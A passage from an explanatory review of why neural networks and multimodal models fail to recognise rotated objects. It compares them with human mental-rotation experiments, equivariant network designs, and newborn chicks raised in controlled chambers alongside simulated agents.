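The evidence for photographer bias is good but indirect. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, correct answers clustered at a few angles, while confident errors were spread almost evenly over all angles. A search for the training photographs most similar to the test pictures also supported the idea that ImageNet lacks uncommon poses. Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which have no unusual angles. But Alcorn and colleagues also hypothesize that the networks are fragile even near familiar poses. The failures after turns of 8 to 10 degrees fit this hypothesis better than they fit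 a simple lack of uncommon poses in the training data. The benefit of larger collections fits both explanations, because they contain more odd views and also more examples near the common ones.

A second cause is that a classifier can reduce its training loss with any feature that separates the labels. If yellow paint with black stripes is enough to tell a school bus from the 999 other labels, learning the shape of the bus would reduce the loss very little. The same applies to a patch of fur or a road in the background. These features may disappear when the object turns, or cause errors when they appear with a different object.

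Abbas and Deny found direct evidence that networks rely on backgrounds. The weaker networks did better on a turned object when its background stayed upright, and their accuracy fell when only the background rotated. The best networks did better when the natural background was removed. But Alcorn and colleagues used only plain backgrounds and their network still failed, so reliance on backgrounds cannot explain all failures at new angles. Texture and local detail are plausible causes, but none of these experiments varied texture separately from shape, so on this evidence their role is a conjecture.

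The standard training objective also has no term that rewards a network for giving the same code to different views of an object. Suppose one unit responds to buses seen from the side and another to buses seen from the front, like Poggio and Edelman's stored views. The side view gives the code (1, 0) and the front view gives (0, 1). If the score for "bus" is the sum of the two units, both views score 1 and get the right label, and the loss is as low as it would be if the codes were identical. A view from above gives (0, 0), so it scores 0 and the network has no basis for labeling it a bus.

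Lindsey and Issa's measurements support this account, since training made networks' codes more sensitive to pose and viewpoint even as the networks got better at recognising objects. Alcorn and colleagues also found evidence for it when they retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus random poses of their 30 objects. The network's error rate fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on new poses of those objects, but was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same categories. The network had learned what particular objects look like from many sides, and little of this carried over to other objects with the same label.

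Thirty objects are very few, and Siddiqui and colleagues' networks generalised better when trained on more objects, so the result does not show that varied views fail in general. These experiments on photographs also cannot show whether an objective that explicitly rewards similar codes across views would remove the failure.

### Recognising a turn and recognising a turned object

By 2025, researchers were running similar tests on multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words. Many of these experiments test whether a model can tell how an object or picture is turned, rather than what the object is. A model can succeed at naming objects and still fail at judging orientation, because a perfectly view-invariant code is enough to name an object from every side but holds no information about which way the object is facing.

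*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell how far a photograph had been rotated anticlockwise, with 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees as the options. Rotating a picture in its own plane brings no new surface into view. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 50 photographs when the researchers asked the question directly. Guessing would give 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
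|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers removed photographs that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all seem to notice when a picture is on its side, but they don't reliably tell which side. A model that recognized this but guessed the side would have scores at 90 and 270 degrees that add up to 100. GPT-5's add up to 100, o3's to 93 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 90.

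Niu and colleagues made a weaker model, GPT-4o, better at judging how far a picture had been rotated. They rotated each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o about each version, subtracted the extra rotation from each answer and took the majority. This helped because one of the four versions is always upright and another is always upside down, and GPT-4o recognises both well. Its accuracy rose sharply at 90 and 270 degrees and dropped slightly at 0 and 180, which left it between 80% and 88% at every angle. Extra training on 1,000 other photographs was less successful. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned to recognise upside-down pictures, but whenever it improved at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa.

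Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, also tested rotation in depth. Their benchmark, DORI, has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 67 kinds of object. Coarse questions ask, for example, whether a car faces the camera, and fine ones ask for an angle. A box marks the object, so models should not fail because they can't find or name it. The best scores among 24 models were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the fine ones, compared with about 26% and 17% for guessing. The best commercial model scored about 20 points below a group of 14 experts.

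GPT-5-mini scored 51.5% on the coarse questions and 42.9% on the fine ones, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.2% and 33.8%. GPT-4o scored below chance on the coarse questions, at 19.0%, but had the highest score of any model on the fine ones. A model that can estimate an angle should be able to tell front from back, so GPT-4o's low coarse score probably reflects how it handled the questions as much as what it could see. Other models' scores also changed sharply when the researchers changed the prompt format.

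Tasnim and colleagues blame training methods that match pictures to captions, arguing that captions rarely depend on exact angles. They did not test this by training models from scratch with different methods. They did find that after training on about 27,000 examples from DORI, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights gained 37 to 43 points on questions it had not seen.

Two other benchmarks point to the same weakness. According to *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), SpinBench splits the ability to imagine another point of view into smaller skills, including understanding rotation, on which a wide range of models did poorly. *Rotated, but How Far?* adds its own benchmark, OR-Bench, which tests object rotation in coarse and fine steps. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) observes that both RotBench and SpinBench supply the relevant pictures or candidate views, so a model only has to read off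 or compare what is there. A low score therefore cannot be explained by a failure to imagine an unseen side.

These tests provide little evidence about whether the models would recognise the objects. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests this more directly, because it counts recognising a turned object as part of mental rotation. The 13 models it tested typically scored near chance, but their scores also cover questions about position, navigation and imagined transformations. Ollikka and colleagues found in 2025 that people were still better than most large multimodal models at naming objects in unusual poses, with Google's Gemini the main exception. Versions of Gemini differ, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 40% on photographs turned by 270 degrees is not evidence that it would fail to name the objects in them.

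## Viewing time and mental rotation

A feed-forward image classifier passes each image once through a fixed number of layers, so it does as much computation on an upright truck as on an overturned one. People, by contrast, can keep looking at a picture they don't recognise. If they recognise unusual views by doing more processing, they should take longer to recognise objects that have been rotated further, and do worse if that processing is interrupted. Experiments support both predictions, but it is much less clear what the extra processing consists of and whether a network needs it.

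### Response time and angle

Shepard and Metzler (1971) made the classic measurement in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings, pulling one lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and another if they did not. Each shape was an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In the "different" pairs, one shape was the mirror image of the other, so both had the same parts and participants could not tell them apart by any single feature.

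In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, when the two shapes were the same, response time rose linearly with the angle between the views, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Participants got only 3.2% of the pairs wrong. All eight said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average speed of this "mental rotation" at roughly 60 degrees per second, which corresponds to a 3-second rise in response time over 180 degrees. A 5-second rise corresponds to 36 degrees per second.

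Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the picture plane, although they change the image in a much more complicated way. This suggests that people mentally rotated something like a three-dimensional object rather than a flat picture. Shepard and Metzler made this easier by leaving out views in which one part of the arm completely hid another.

Naming a familiar object is a different task from comparing two unfamiliar shapes. Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, tested it with drawings rotated in the picture plane. The first time 16 students named a set of 36 watercolour drawings, they took 129 milliseconds longer for upside-down drawings than for upright ones. With 12 other students and black-and-white outlines, a rotation of 120 degrees added 280 milliseconds. This is about 430 degrees a second, seven times the speed for the cubes.

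The difference in speed might only reflect the simpler task, so Jolicoeur had another 12 students look at the same drawings and judge whether each object would face left or right if it were upright. Psychologists think this task requires mental rotation. Response times rose equally steeply in the two tasks between 0 and 120 degrees, and Jolicoeur suggested that people may name a new picture by mentally rotating it.

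Practice affected the tasks differently, however. When the same drawings were repeated at new angles, the effect of angle on naming shrank, but it returned at full strength with a new set of drawings. In the left-or-right task, it did not shrink over six rounds. In *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson (1998) made the drawings appear to spin, either by rotating them or by using the illusion of motion that follows a long look at something turning. Apparent motion sped up or slowed down the left-or-right judgement, depending on its direction, as one would expect if people were turning a mental image. It had no effect on naming. The equal slopes found in 1985 therefore probably came from different processes.

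The delay in naming could also come from people double-checking an answer they already had. In *The effect of prior experience on recognition thresholds for plane-disoriented pictures* (1999), people had no time limit and chose from 126 written names, so they could double-check without penalty. Rotated pictures were still harder to recognise, and experience with an object reduced this difficulty but did not remove it.

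### Cutting the processing short

Response times show that people do more processing on turned objects, but not how much recognition depends on that extra processing. Ollikka and colleagues tested this by limiting how long people could look. Of their 147 pictures, 51 showed computer models of objects upright and 96 showed the same objects turned, all without a background. The 24 observers were students in Finland, and each saw any given object in only one pose. Half saw each of their pictures for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering coloured checkerboard, called a mask, then covered the screen for half a second to interrupt further processing, and two names appeared for the observer to choose from. Later the observers saw the same pictures for as long as they liked, with the names on screen from the start, and took 2 seconds on average.

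The researchers gave the same two-way choice to five image networks and seven models that handle both pictures and text. All date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
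| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited time, people's recognition was view-invariant on this test, though their scores were so close to 100% that a difference would be hard to detect. At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly as the five networks on turned objects. The networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on the same kind of pictures when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the pictures' artificial look does not explain their lower scores on turned objects.

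The choice of pictures did count against the networks, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. They had given EfficientNet, the most robust open network they knew of, 180 random rotations of each object. They then picked one rotation that it recognised and one that it missed, except for six objects that it always recognised. Almost half of the turned pictures, 45 out of 96, were therefore there because a neural network had failed on them. Among random rotations the share is much smaller, and the researchers give a figure of 14.5% from Abbas and Deny's work. With that share, the five networks' scores on the pictures that EfficientNet had recognised and on those it had missed would average about

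0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76%.

This is a fairer estimate than 67.1%, but it is still more than 20 points below people with unlimited time. Even on the pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, SWAG reached only 82%, while people were almost perfect.

People and networks had similar scores at 40 milliseconds but made different mistakes. Error consistency, which measures agreement beyond chance on which pictures two observers get right, was significantly higher between two networks than between a network and a group of people. On average, people's errors were unrelated to the networks' errors. People also agreed less with one another than the networks did. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treated 30 pairings as independent, although the same five networks appear in all of them. The pictures were also chosen based on EfficientNet's failures, which raises the agreement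 among networks because they tend to share its weaknesses.

All five networks mistook a turned stretcher for a matchstick, while three of the four people who saw it for 40 milliseconds got it right. All five networks recognised a turned jellyfish that three out of four people took for a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues think that people who see an object only briefly rely on its overall structure, while networks rely on details such as the stretcher's matchstick-like legs or the pattern on the jellyfish. They add that testing this properly would require varying an object's texture separately from its structure. Many of the pictures that people got wrong at 40 milliseconds showed a long object end-on, a view that Marr's theory predicts is hard to recognise.

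In a smaller experiment, *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) showed 15 people pictures of 176 computer-modelled objects, turned in depth, for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask. People and feed-forward networks had the most trouble with the same angles, especially views from the top or bottom, but people were consistently more accurate. The two again made different errors. People may have stayed ahead because they had more time than in either of Ollikka and colleagues' short exposures.

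### What the extra time might be for

The simplest explanation is that people accumulate evidence. A glance gives the brain a noisy signal in favour of each possible answer, and the brain adds up these signals until one answer is far enough ahead. An unusual view gives a weaker signal, so people take longer to answer.

A rough calculation suggests that steady accumulation of evidence comes close to explaining the gain from longer viewing, without any special process for turned objects. If the brain adds up independent signals, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of viewing time, so it should be √(150/40), or 1.9, times as high at 150 milliseconds as at 40. For turned objects, observers were 69.8% correct at 40 milliseconds, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.52 in a two-way choice. Multiplying by 1.9 gives 1.0, or 84% correct. The observers scored 88.4%, with a margin of error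 of 4 points. For upright objects, the same calculation starts from 90.2% and predicts 99%, and the observers scored 98.0%. The calculation assumes that the brain gathers evidence only while the picture is on the screen and that all pictures are equally difficult.

More time would not help a feed-forward network in this way. Its calculation normally has no noise to average out, so the same picture gives the same answer every time. If people who see a picture for 40 milliseconds mainly lack evidence, they and the networks fail for different reasons, which would fit the different mistakes they make.

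Another candidate is feedback within the visual cortex. Signals travel from early areas to later ones, but they also travel back and sideways within an area, which is called recurrent processing. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that it helps the brain to group features, fill in missing ones and recognise partly hidden objects. Turned objects often hide some of their own parts, so recurrent processing could plausibly help with them too. A mask after 40 milliseconds may interrupt the feedback, while 150 milliseconds may give it time to work. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested a recurrent network on objects in unusual poses. A feed-forward network can do something loosely comparable by using more of its layers, and Bonnen and colleagues found that the layer at which a multi-view model's answer settles is related to how long people take.

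People with unlimited time can also move their eyes over an object and combine what they see from several glances, with help from areas outside the visual cortex. According to Ollikka and colleagues, this probably starts at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance, so it cannot explain the rise of almost 19 points in accuracy on turned objects between 40 and 150 milliseconds. It could explain some or all of the remaining 10 points.

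Those last 10 points could also come from when the names appeared. In the unlimited condition, the two names appeared with the picture, so people could check each name against it. With short exposures, the names came after the mask, so people could only compare them with a memory of the picture. The experiment changed the viewing time and the timing of the names together, so it cannot separate their effects.

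Most models that read text beat the image networks, but the scores in the table do not fit well with the idea that they did so by using the names to interpret a picture. SigLIP only calculates how well a picture matches each name and cannot use the names to reinterpret the picture, but it did as well as GPT-4o. Both Claude models could read the names and did worse than the average image network. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong. Rewording the prompt also changed scores slightly. On the pictures that EfficientNet had missed, it lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

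Gemini's results are the strongest evidence that a machine does not need long deliberation to recognise rotated objects. The prompt asked for one or two words, which left almost no room for reasoning in text, yet Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a point of people with unlimited viewing time. It may have done well because its training included more pictures, more rotated objects, or even these same objects, whose 3D models came from a public website. Google has published too little about Gemini's training to settle the question.

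### A network that turns objects before comparing them

In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum and colleagues tried to build the extra step into a network. Their plain networks could not learn to match shapes turned in depth. They first had 19 people in virtual-reality headsets compare pairs of Shepard and Metzler's cube shapes, turned by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees about the vertical axis, and analysed data from 15 of them. In some sessions people could turn one shape with a thumbstick, but it vanished while it turned, so they could not watch it come into line.

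Response time rose with the angle between the shapes whether or not people had the thumbstick. But people who had it used it an average of only 1.05 times per trial, for turns of about 73 degrees, and usually answered once the shapes were within 45 degrees of each other. This looks more like a few jumps than a smooth rotation at constant speed. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that people roughly describe a shape as a series of steps from cube to cube, and that the description stays the same while the shape turns within one quarter of the circle. For example, a shape described as "back, right, up" becomes "left, back, up" after a quarter-turn that moves its right side to the back. To compare two shapes, a person would only need to bring them into the same quarter.

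The model has three parts, which the researchers trained separately:

- An encoder turns each picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers. It learned from 50,000 pairs of pictures showing the same shape from different viewpoints. In each pair, the program rotated the grid from one picture to match the other viewpoint, and the network then had to reconstruct the other picture from it. This makes the grid equivariant, so that it turns as the object turns.
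- A second network reads the series of steps from the grid. It learned from 201,600 examples with the correct steps supplied.
- A small third network compares the two series and gives one of five answers, which are "same", "mirror image", a quarter-turn in either direction or a half-turn. If it chooses a turn, the program rotates one of the grids by that amount and runs the second and third networks again.

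The model was right 96.1% of the time on shapes it had not been trained on, compared with 91.1% for people without the thumbstick and 95.3% for people with it. It made no turns at 0 degrees and averaged 0.71 turns at 60 degrees and 1.03 at both 120 and 180. If each turn takes a fixed time, the model reproduces the rise in people's response times up to 120 degrees but not the further rise to 180. Its mistakes were unrelated to people's.

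The researchers then removed parts of the model to see which ones it needed. Without the three-dimensional grid, the second network could not learn to read the steps reliably, and the model failed. Without any turns, the model scored 97.0%, slightly better than the full version. Turning mattered only when the researchers cut the third network down to one layer, which scored 96.1% with turns and 86.2% without. Extra layers can therefore replace repeated turns, at least for these shapes, but the model still needed a code that captures depth. This is evidence against the idea that networks fail at new views mainly because they process each image only once.

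The model works only on shapes built like those it was trained on. People do not need thousands of examples of a new kind of object, and they are not given a list of the cubes that make it up. The model suggests one reason why people might mentally rotate objects even if they could recognise them without rotation, which is that rotation also reveals the angle between two objects. A perfectly invariant code discards that angle.

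### Undoing a turn inside the network

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tested a more general version of the same idea, in which the network can learn the effect of a rotation from examples. A "latent operator" is a matrix of weights, φ, that changes the network's internal code as one small step of rotation would. If one step is 36 degrees, applying φ four times corresponds to a rotation of 144 degrees, and applying its inverse four times undoes that rotation. The network can therefore handle angles missing from its training, provided that φ still works when applied more times than in training.

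In training, the network sees the same image x turned by k₁ steps and by k₂ steps, and the program, which knows both numbers, undoes the turns:

Z₁ = φ^(−k₁) f(x₁), Z₂ = φ^(−k₂) f(x₂).

Here f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the network's codes for the two turned images. Training reduces the classification error on Z₁ plus the squared distance between Z₁ and Z₂, so Z₁ and Z₂ should both come to describe the upright image. The researchers fixed φ in advance in one version. In another, the network learned φ, with an added penalty that pushes it to return to its starting point after enough steps.

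At test time, the network receives no information about how far the image has been rotated. The program undoes every possible rotation in the network's code for the image and compares each result with the stored codes of 2,000 upright examples. It then classifies the version that matches most closely. An ordinary feed-forward network does not do this extra processing.

Dinh and Deny used blue handwritten digits on random black-and-white checkerboards. They trained the network on rotations of up to 72 degrees either way in the picture plane and tested it on the full circle. Without an operator, accuracy was 74% to 79% at the trained angles but 25% to 32% beyond them. With a fixed operator and the search, accuracy was 86% to 87% at every angle, and a learned operator did about as well.

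Most of the remaining errors came from the search. When the researchers gave the network the true angle, accuracy rose to about 96%. In a separate check with 2,000 stored examples, the search found the correct angle 72% of the time, though the predicted digit was still correct 87% of the time. With 100 stored examples, those figures fell to 54% and 76%. Learned operators were also less reliable for shifts in position, with accuracy falling to about 72% at the largest horizontal shifts.

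The test is much simpler than recognizing the trucks and stretchers on which networks failed. A digit rotated in the picture plane has no hidden side, and a single layer can produce a code that the operator can work on. Dinh and Deny do not know how many layers rotation in depth would need, and they cannot guarantee that an operator stays accurate beyond its training angles. Nobody had yet shown that the method works at untrained angles on large collections of realistic images. The first part of Khazoum and colleagues' model does rotate objects in depth, but it learned this from tens of thousands of paired views of shapes all built in the same way.

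## Chicks and networks raised on the same views

An adult who recognises an overturned truck has watched objects turn, fall and roll for decades, while an image network has mostly seen still photographs taken from the angles photographers prefer. When the two perform differently, the cause could be how they learn or what they have seen. Researchers can separate these causes by studying newly hatched chicks. In controlled rearing, a chick lives from its first day in a room where the experimenter chooses everything it sees. A programmer can then build a virtual copy of the room and put a simulated animal in it.

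Chicks raised with one object, turning through only 60 degrees, recognise it from new angles, but machines raised in a copy of the same room do not. If both had the same experience, the difference would seem to lie in the learner. Each step of this argument needs checking, including the assumption that two learners in the same room have the same experience.

### A week with one object

The claim about chicks comes from Wood's *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013). *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes the chambers. The eggs hatch in darkness, and the researchers move each chick in darkness to its own chamber, which is 66 centimetres long, 42 wide and 69 high. The two end walls are computer screens, the other two walls are plain white plastic, and the floor is black wire mesh. Transparent troughs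 in the floor hold water and grain. The researchers use grain because a heap of it has no fixed shape that a chick could learn as an object. They look after the birds in the dark, using night-vision goggles. A camera in the ceiling records the chick's position nine times a second, day and night, and a program adds up the time the chick spends in the third of the floor next to each screen.

The method relies on imprinting, in which a chick becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching, usually its mother, and tries to stay near it. Chicks stop learning about the object after the first few days, so a long series of tests hardly changes what they know.

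In the first week of Wood's experiment, the chamber contained one computer-made object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every 6 seconds. It moved to the opposite screen every two hours, after a minute of darkness. Each chick saw either the front or the side of one of two possible objects. Walking around changed the size and proportions of the image on the chick's eye, but because the screen was flat, it never revealed a side of the object that the animation didn't show.

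The chicks were tested in the second week. For 20 minutes of every hour, one screen showed the object the chick had been raised with and the other showed a lure. For the other 40 minutes, one screen played the training animation and the other was blank. The chick's object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The lure had the same size and colour and always appeared from the viewpoint range the chick had been raised with. On most trials, the lure's image was therefore closer to the training images than the image of the chick's own object was.

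*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that chicks spent 88% of their time near the training animation when the alternative was a blank screen. The lowest figure for any one chick was 72%. In the tests against the lure, 87% of the chicks chose the object they were raised with significantly more often than chance.

Later papers differ on how many chicks took part. Pandey and colleagues give 35, as does *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021), which divides them among three experiments. Pak and colleagues' statistics imply only 23. The 87% figure must come from the smaller group, because 20 out of 23 is 87% and no number of chicks out of 35 rounds to 87%. Pak and colleagues describe four rearing conditions (two objects, each seen from the front or the side), so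 they probably left out one of the three experiments. With 23 birds, the 95% confidence interval for the share of chicks that pass is about 66% to 97%.

### How well chicks do at new angles

These studies call a chick's recognition view-invariant if the chick does better than chance. A harder version of the experiment shows how far above-chance recognition can fall short of the strict definition. Wood and Wood raised ten chicks with only three pictures of an object, taken 15 degrees apart and switched abruptly once a second. They then tested the chicks on 27 ranges of viewpoint, with the object turned up to 60 degrees to either side and tilted up to 60 degrees up or down.

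The chicks were right on 59% of trials, and six of the ten did better than chance. Each bird had 189 trials, so about 57% correct was enough to pass a one-sided test. When the object appeared from its familiar range, the chicks spent 68% of their time with it rather than with the lure, compared with 57% at the new ranges. The 68% figure is based on only 70 trials, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that these chicks were view-tolerant rather than view-invariant.

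Wood and Wood instead emphasise that larger tilts were no harder than smaller ones. The correlation between tilt size and the chicks' performance was −0.06. If that is right, chicks differ from monkeys tested on wire objects, whose recognition got steadily worse as the object turned away from the learned view. However, the correlation comes from only five tilt sizes, so it could easily miss a moderate decline. Chicks did do worse when the direction of the tilt left less of the object in sight, perhaps because it hid the parts they relied on. Adult rats that learned to tell the same two objects apart relied on only parts of each object.

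Simple image matching cannot explain even these modest scores. Wood and Wood programmed a model that chose whichever object's pictures were closer, pixel by pixel, to the training pictures. It chose correctly in 11 of 54 conditions (27 ranges for each of the two objects). A model based on cells in the first visual area of the cortex chose correctly in 15, and the chicks, averaged as a group, did so in 35.

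A chick's ability to recognise objects also depends on the kind of object it grows up with. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports that chicks raised with line drawings of objects stayed at chance after more than 100 hours with them, while chicks raised with objects that had surfaces recognised them across views. The speed and smoothness of the movement matter too. Wood's 2013 chicks that saw smooth movement over 60 degrees did significantly better than those that saw three pictures. Wood concluded in 2013 that the machinery for invariant recognition is "an inherent feature of the newborn brain". The later experiments are compatible with that, but they show that the machinery works only when the young animal gets the right kind of visual input.

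The claim about chicks holds in a weaker form. Most chicks raised with one solid-looking, smoothly moving object can recognise it from new angles at above-chance rates, even when a different object looks more familiar.

### Agents raised in a copy of the chamber

Pak and colleagues call their comparison a newborn embodied Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. In their version, the machine has a simulated body and passes if it behaves like a chick raised the same way.

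The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and put simulated animals, called agents, inside. At each step, an agent received a 96-by-96-pixel image from a camera on its head. The agent could then move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stay still. The image passed through two convolutional layers, called the visual encoder, and then through two layers of 128 units that selected the action.

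The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions followed by a reward become more likely. Nobody rewarded the agents for approaching the object, because chicks get no such reward. Instead, each agent had one of three "curiosity" programs, which gave larger rewards for more novel pictures:

- Intrinsic Curiosity tries to predict what the agent will see next, given what it sees now and what it does. The reward depends on how wrong the prediction is.
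- Random Network Distillation passes each picture through a network with fixed random weights, while a second network learns to predict the output. Predictions are worse for unfamiliar pictures, so these earn more.
- Contrastive Curiosity compares the code for the current picture with the codes for earlier ones and gives a larger reward the further apart they are.

Pak and colleagues raised 312 agents, 26 for each combination of the three programs and four rearing conditions. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers then froze its weights, to imitate the end of imprinting, and gave it 40 test trials at each of the 12 viewpoint ranges.

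The table shows how much time chicks and agents spent near the training object when the other screen was blank. Chance is 50%.

| Learner | Time near the training object |
|---|---|
| Chicks | 88% |
| Agents with Intrinsic Curiosity | 67% |
| Agents with Random Network Distillation | 59% |
| Agents with Contrastive Curiosity | 50% |

Every chick approached the object significantly more than chance, but only 37% of the agents did. In the tests against the lure, 5% of the agents significantly preferred their own object, 21% significantly preferred the lure, and 74% had no reliable preference. Pak and colleagues call the first group view-invariant and the second view-dependent. The average agent scored far below the average chick in three of the four rearing conditions.

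### What approaching the lure shows

Pak and colleagues reason that an agent that seeks out the training picture will go to the lure, because the lure's picture is closer to the training picture. This would be a sound test of view dependence in an animal attached to its object, but these agents had learned from rewards for novelty, and their behaviour has other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that some agents recognised their own object from the new angle and approached the other because it was new. Human infants and adult animals sometimes choose something unfamiliar over something familiar. An agent that did this would recognise the object across views but still count as view-dependent. This explanation is unlikely, because the agents received no rewards during the test and were only repeating habits from training. They had never had two objects to choose between in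 training, so they had little chance to learn to choose the newer one.

The agents may also have followed a simpler cue than the object's identity. The lure always faced the agent at its training angle, while the correct object was often tilted so that less of it was visible. An agent that goes to the screen with the larger patch of colour would often choose the lure without recognising either object.

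The trials that showed the right object from its familiar range can separate these explanations. In these trials, an agent that matches pictures should choose the right object, an agent that seeks novelty should choose the lure, and an agent that follows the larger patch should choose whichever object looks bigger. Wood and Wood checked this for their ten chicks, which chose the right object. Pak and colleagues also tested the agents on the familiar range, but report only results that combine it with the other 11 ranges.

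Some agents had not imprinted, meaning they did not prefer their object to a blank screen, so their choice between two objects does not show whether they recognised either. Only about 115 of the 312 agents made informative choices, and Pak and colleagues do not report how many of the 21% were among them.

If agents with no preference took a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, 5% of them would pass by luck, so the 5% that passed here are not good evidence of success either. Luck cannot explain the 21% that preferred the lure, so some agents did have a real tendency to approach it. The experiment therefore shows clearly that very few of these agents behaved like chicks. It is much weaker evidence that they had view-dependent recognition, because most of them showed no recognition at all.

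### Networks that only look

Pandey and colleagues examined what a network can learn in the same chambers without having to act. They moved a simulated camera forwards, backwards and around each chamber, turning and tilting it as it moved, and collected 10,000 pictures for each of the four rearing conditions. They then trained each network without labels on the pictures from a single condition, so it saw one object from one range of viewpoints.

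With a linear read-out, the five learning methods scored 68.5% to 82.6%, but an untrained 34-layer network reached 76.1%. Smaller networks give better evidence of learning because they score lower before training. The table shows three of Pandey and colleagues' results. SimCLR trains a network to give similar codes to altered copies of one picture, such as copies with changed colours, and different codes to different pictures. The smallest network instead learned from the order of the frames in time.

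| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, frames in order | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 4-layer network began near chance and gained almost 25 points after training on pictures of one object. This is the clearest evidence that a chick's restricted surroundings contain enough information for a network to learn something useful about new angles. Pandey and colleagues also trained networks in which each block of layers learned from its own error signal, because brains probably can't send one error signal back through every layer. Training greatly improved these networks too.

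Chicks raised in these restricted surroundings learn from many images, although most of the images show the same object. Pandey and colleagues estimate that if a brain processes about ten images a second, a newborn that sleeps half the time receives about 430,000 images in its first day and 3 million in its first week. The 10-layer SimCLR network improved until it had about 20,000 images, or about an hour of a chick's life on this estimate, and then levelled off.

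Pak and colleagues' agents also had plenty of pictures to learn from. Each took a million steps, which corresponds to more than two days of a chick's life. But an agent's own actions determine what it sees, and an agent that has not learned to approach the object may spend much of its training looking at white walls. The random camera avoided this problem by sampling the whole chamber. In the earlier study, Lee and colleagues deleted every picture without an object in it. Two learners in the same room can therefore have quite different experiences, which weakens the inference that the learner is at fault because the room was the same.

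### What the read-out adds

The networks had another advantage over the chicks besides the read-out's labelled pictures of both objects. Pandey and colleagues tested the read-out on pictures of both objects turning through each range, while the chicks had to reject a lure shown in the position where it looked most familiar.

Another result shows that the read-out test depends little on memory of a particular object. Pandey and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras worn by adults in their daily lives, then tested them on the chicks' two objects. Compared with networks trained on images from the chamber, some did better, others did worse, and two methods showed no significant difference. SimCLR did better with images from the chamber, while the time-based convolutional networks did better with everyday video.

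Pandey and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need a rich natural world to learn the task. The result also means that a network can pass the test without having seen the object that a chick would have imprinted on. The read-out determines which object is which, so the network only has to provide features that distinguish them. A chick, by contrast, has to remember one object and choose it.

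The test without labels, which compares reconstruction errors for the familiar and the unfamiliar object, comes closer to this. Its statistics allow a rough estimate of how often a choice based on these errors would be right. For the convolutional network, the difference between the two averages had a t-value of 9.0 with about 4,800 pictures, presumably 2,400 of each object. Dividing by the square root of 1,200 gives the difference as a fraction of the spread of individual errors:

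9.0 / √1200 ≈ 0.26.

If the errors follow bell curves with the same spread, a random picture of the familiar object would have a smaller error than a random picture of the other object about 57% of the time. The figure is 55% to 57% for the three vision transformers that passed. These figures are well below the read-out scores. Averaging over the many pictures in a 20-minute trial could raise the share of correct choices, but only at angles where the familiar object has the smaller error on average.

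### From a code to a choice

A network can therefore hold the information needed to recognise an object from new angles while its choices are poor. Lee and colleagues' model of the chicks' choices helps to explain how. It compares each test picture with the average code of the training pictures. The distance is

D = σ₁(x₁ − c₁)² + σ₂(x₂ − c₂)² + …,

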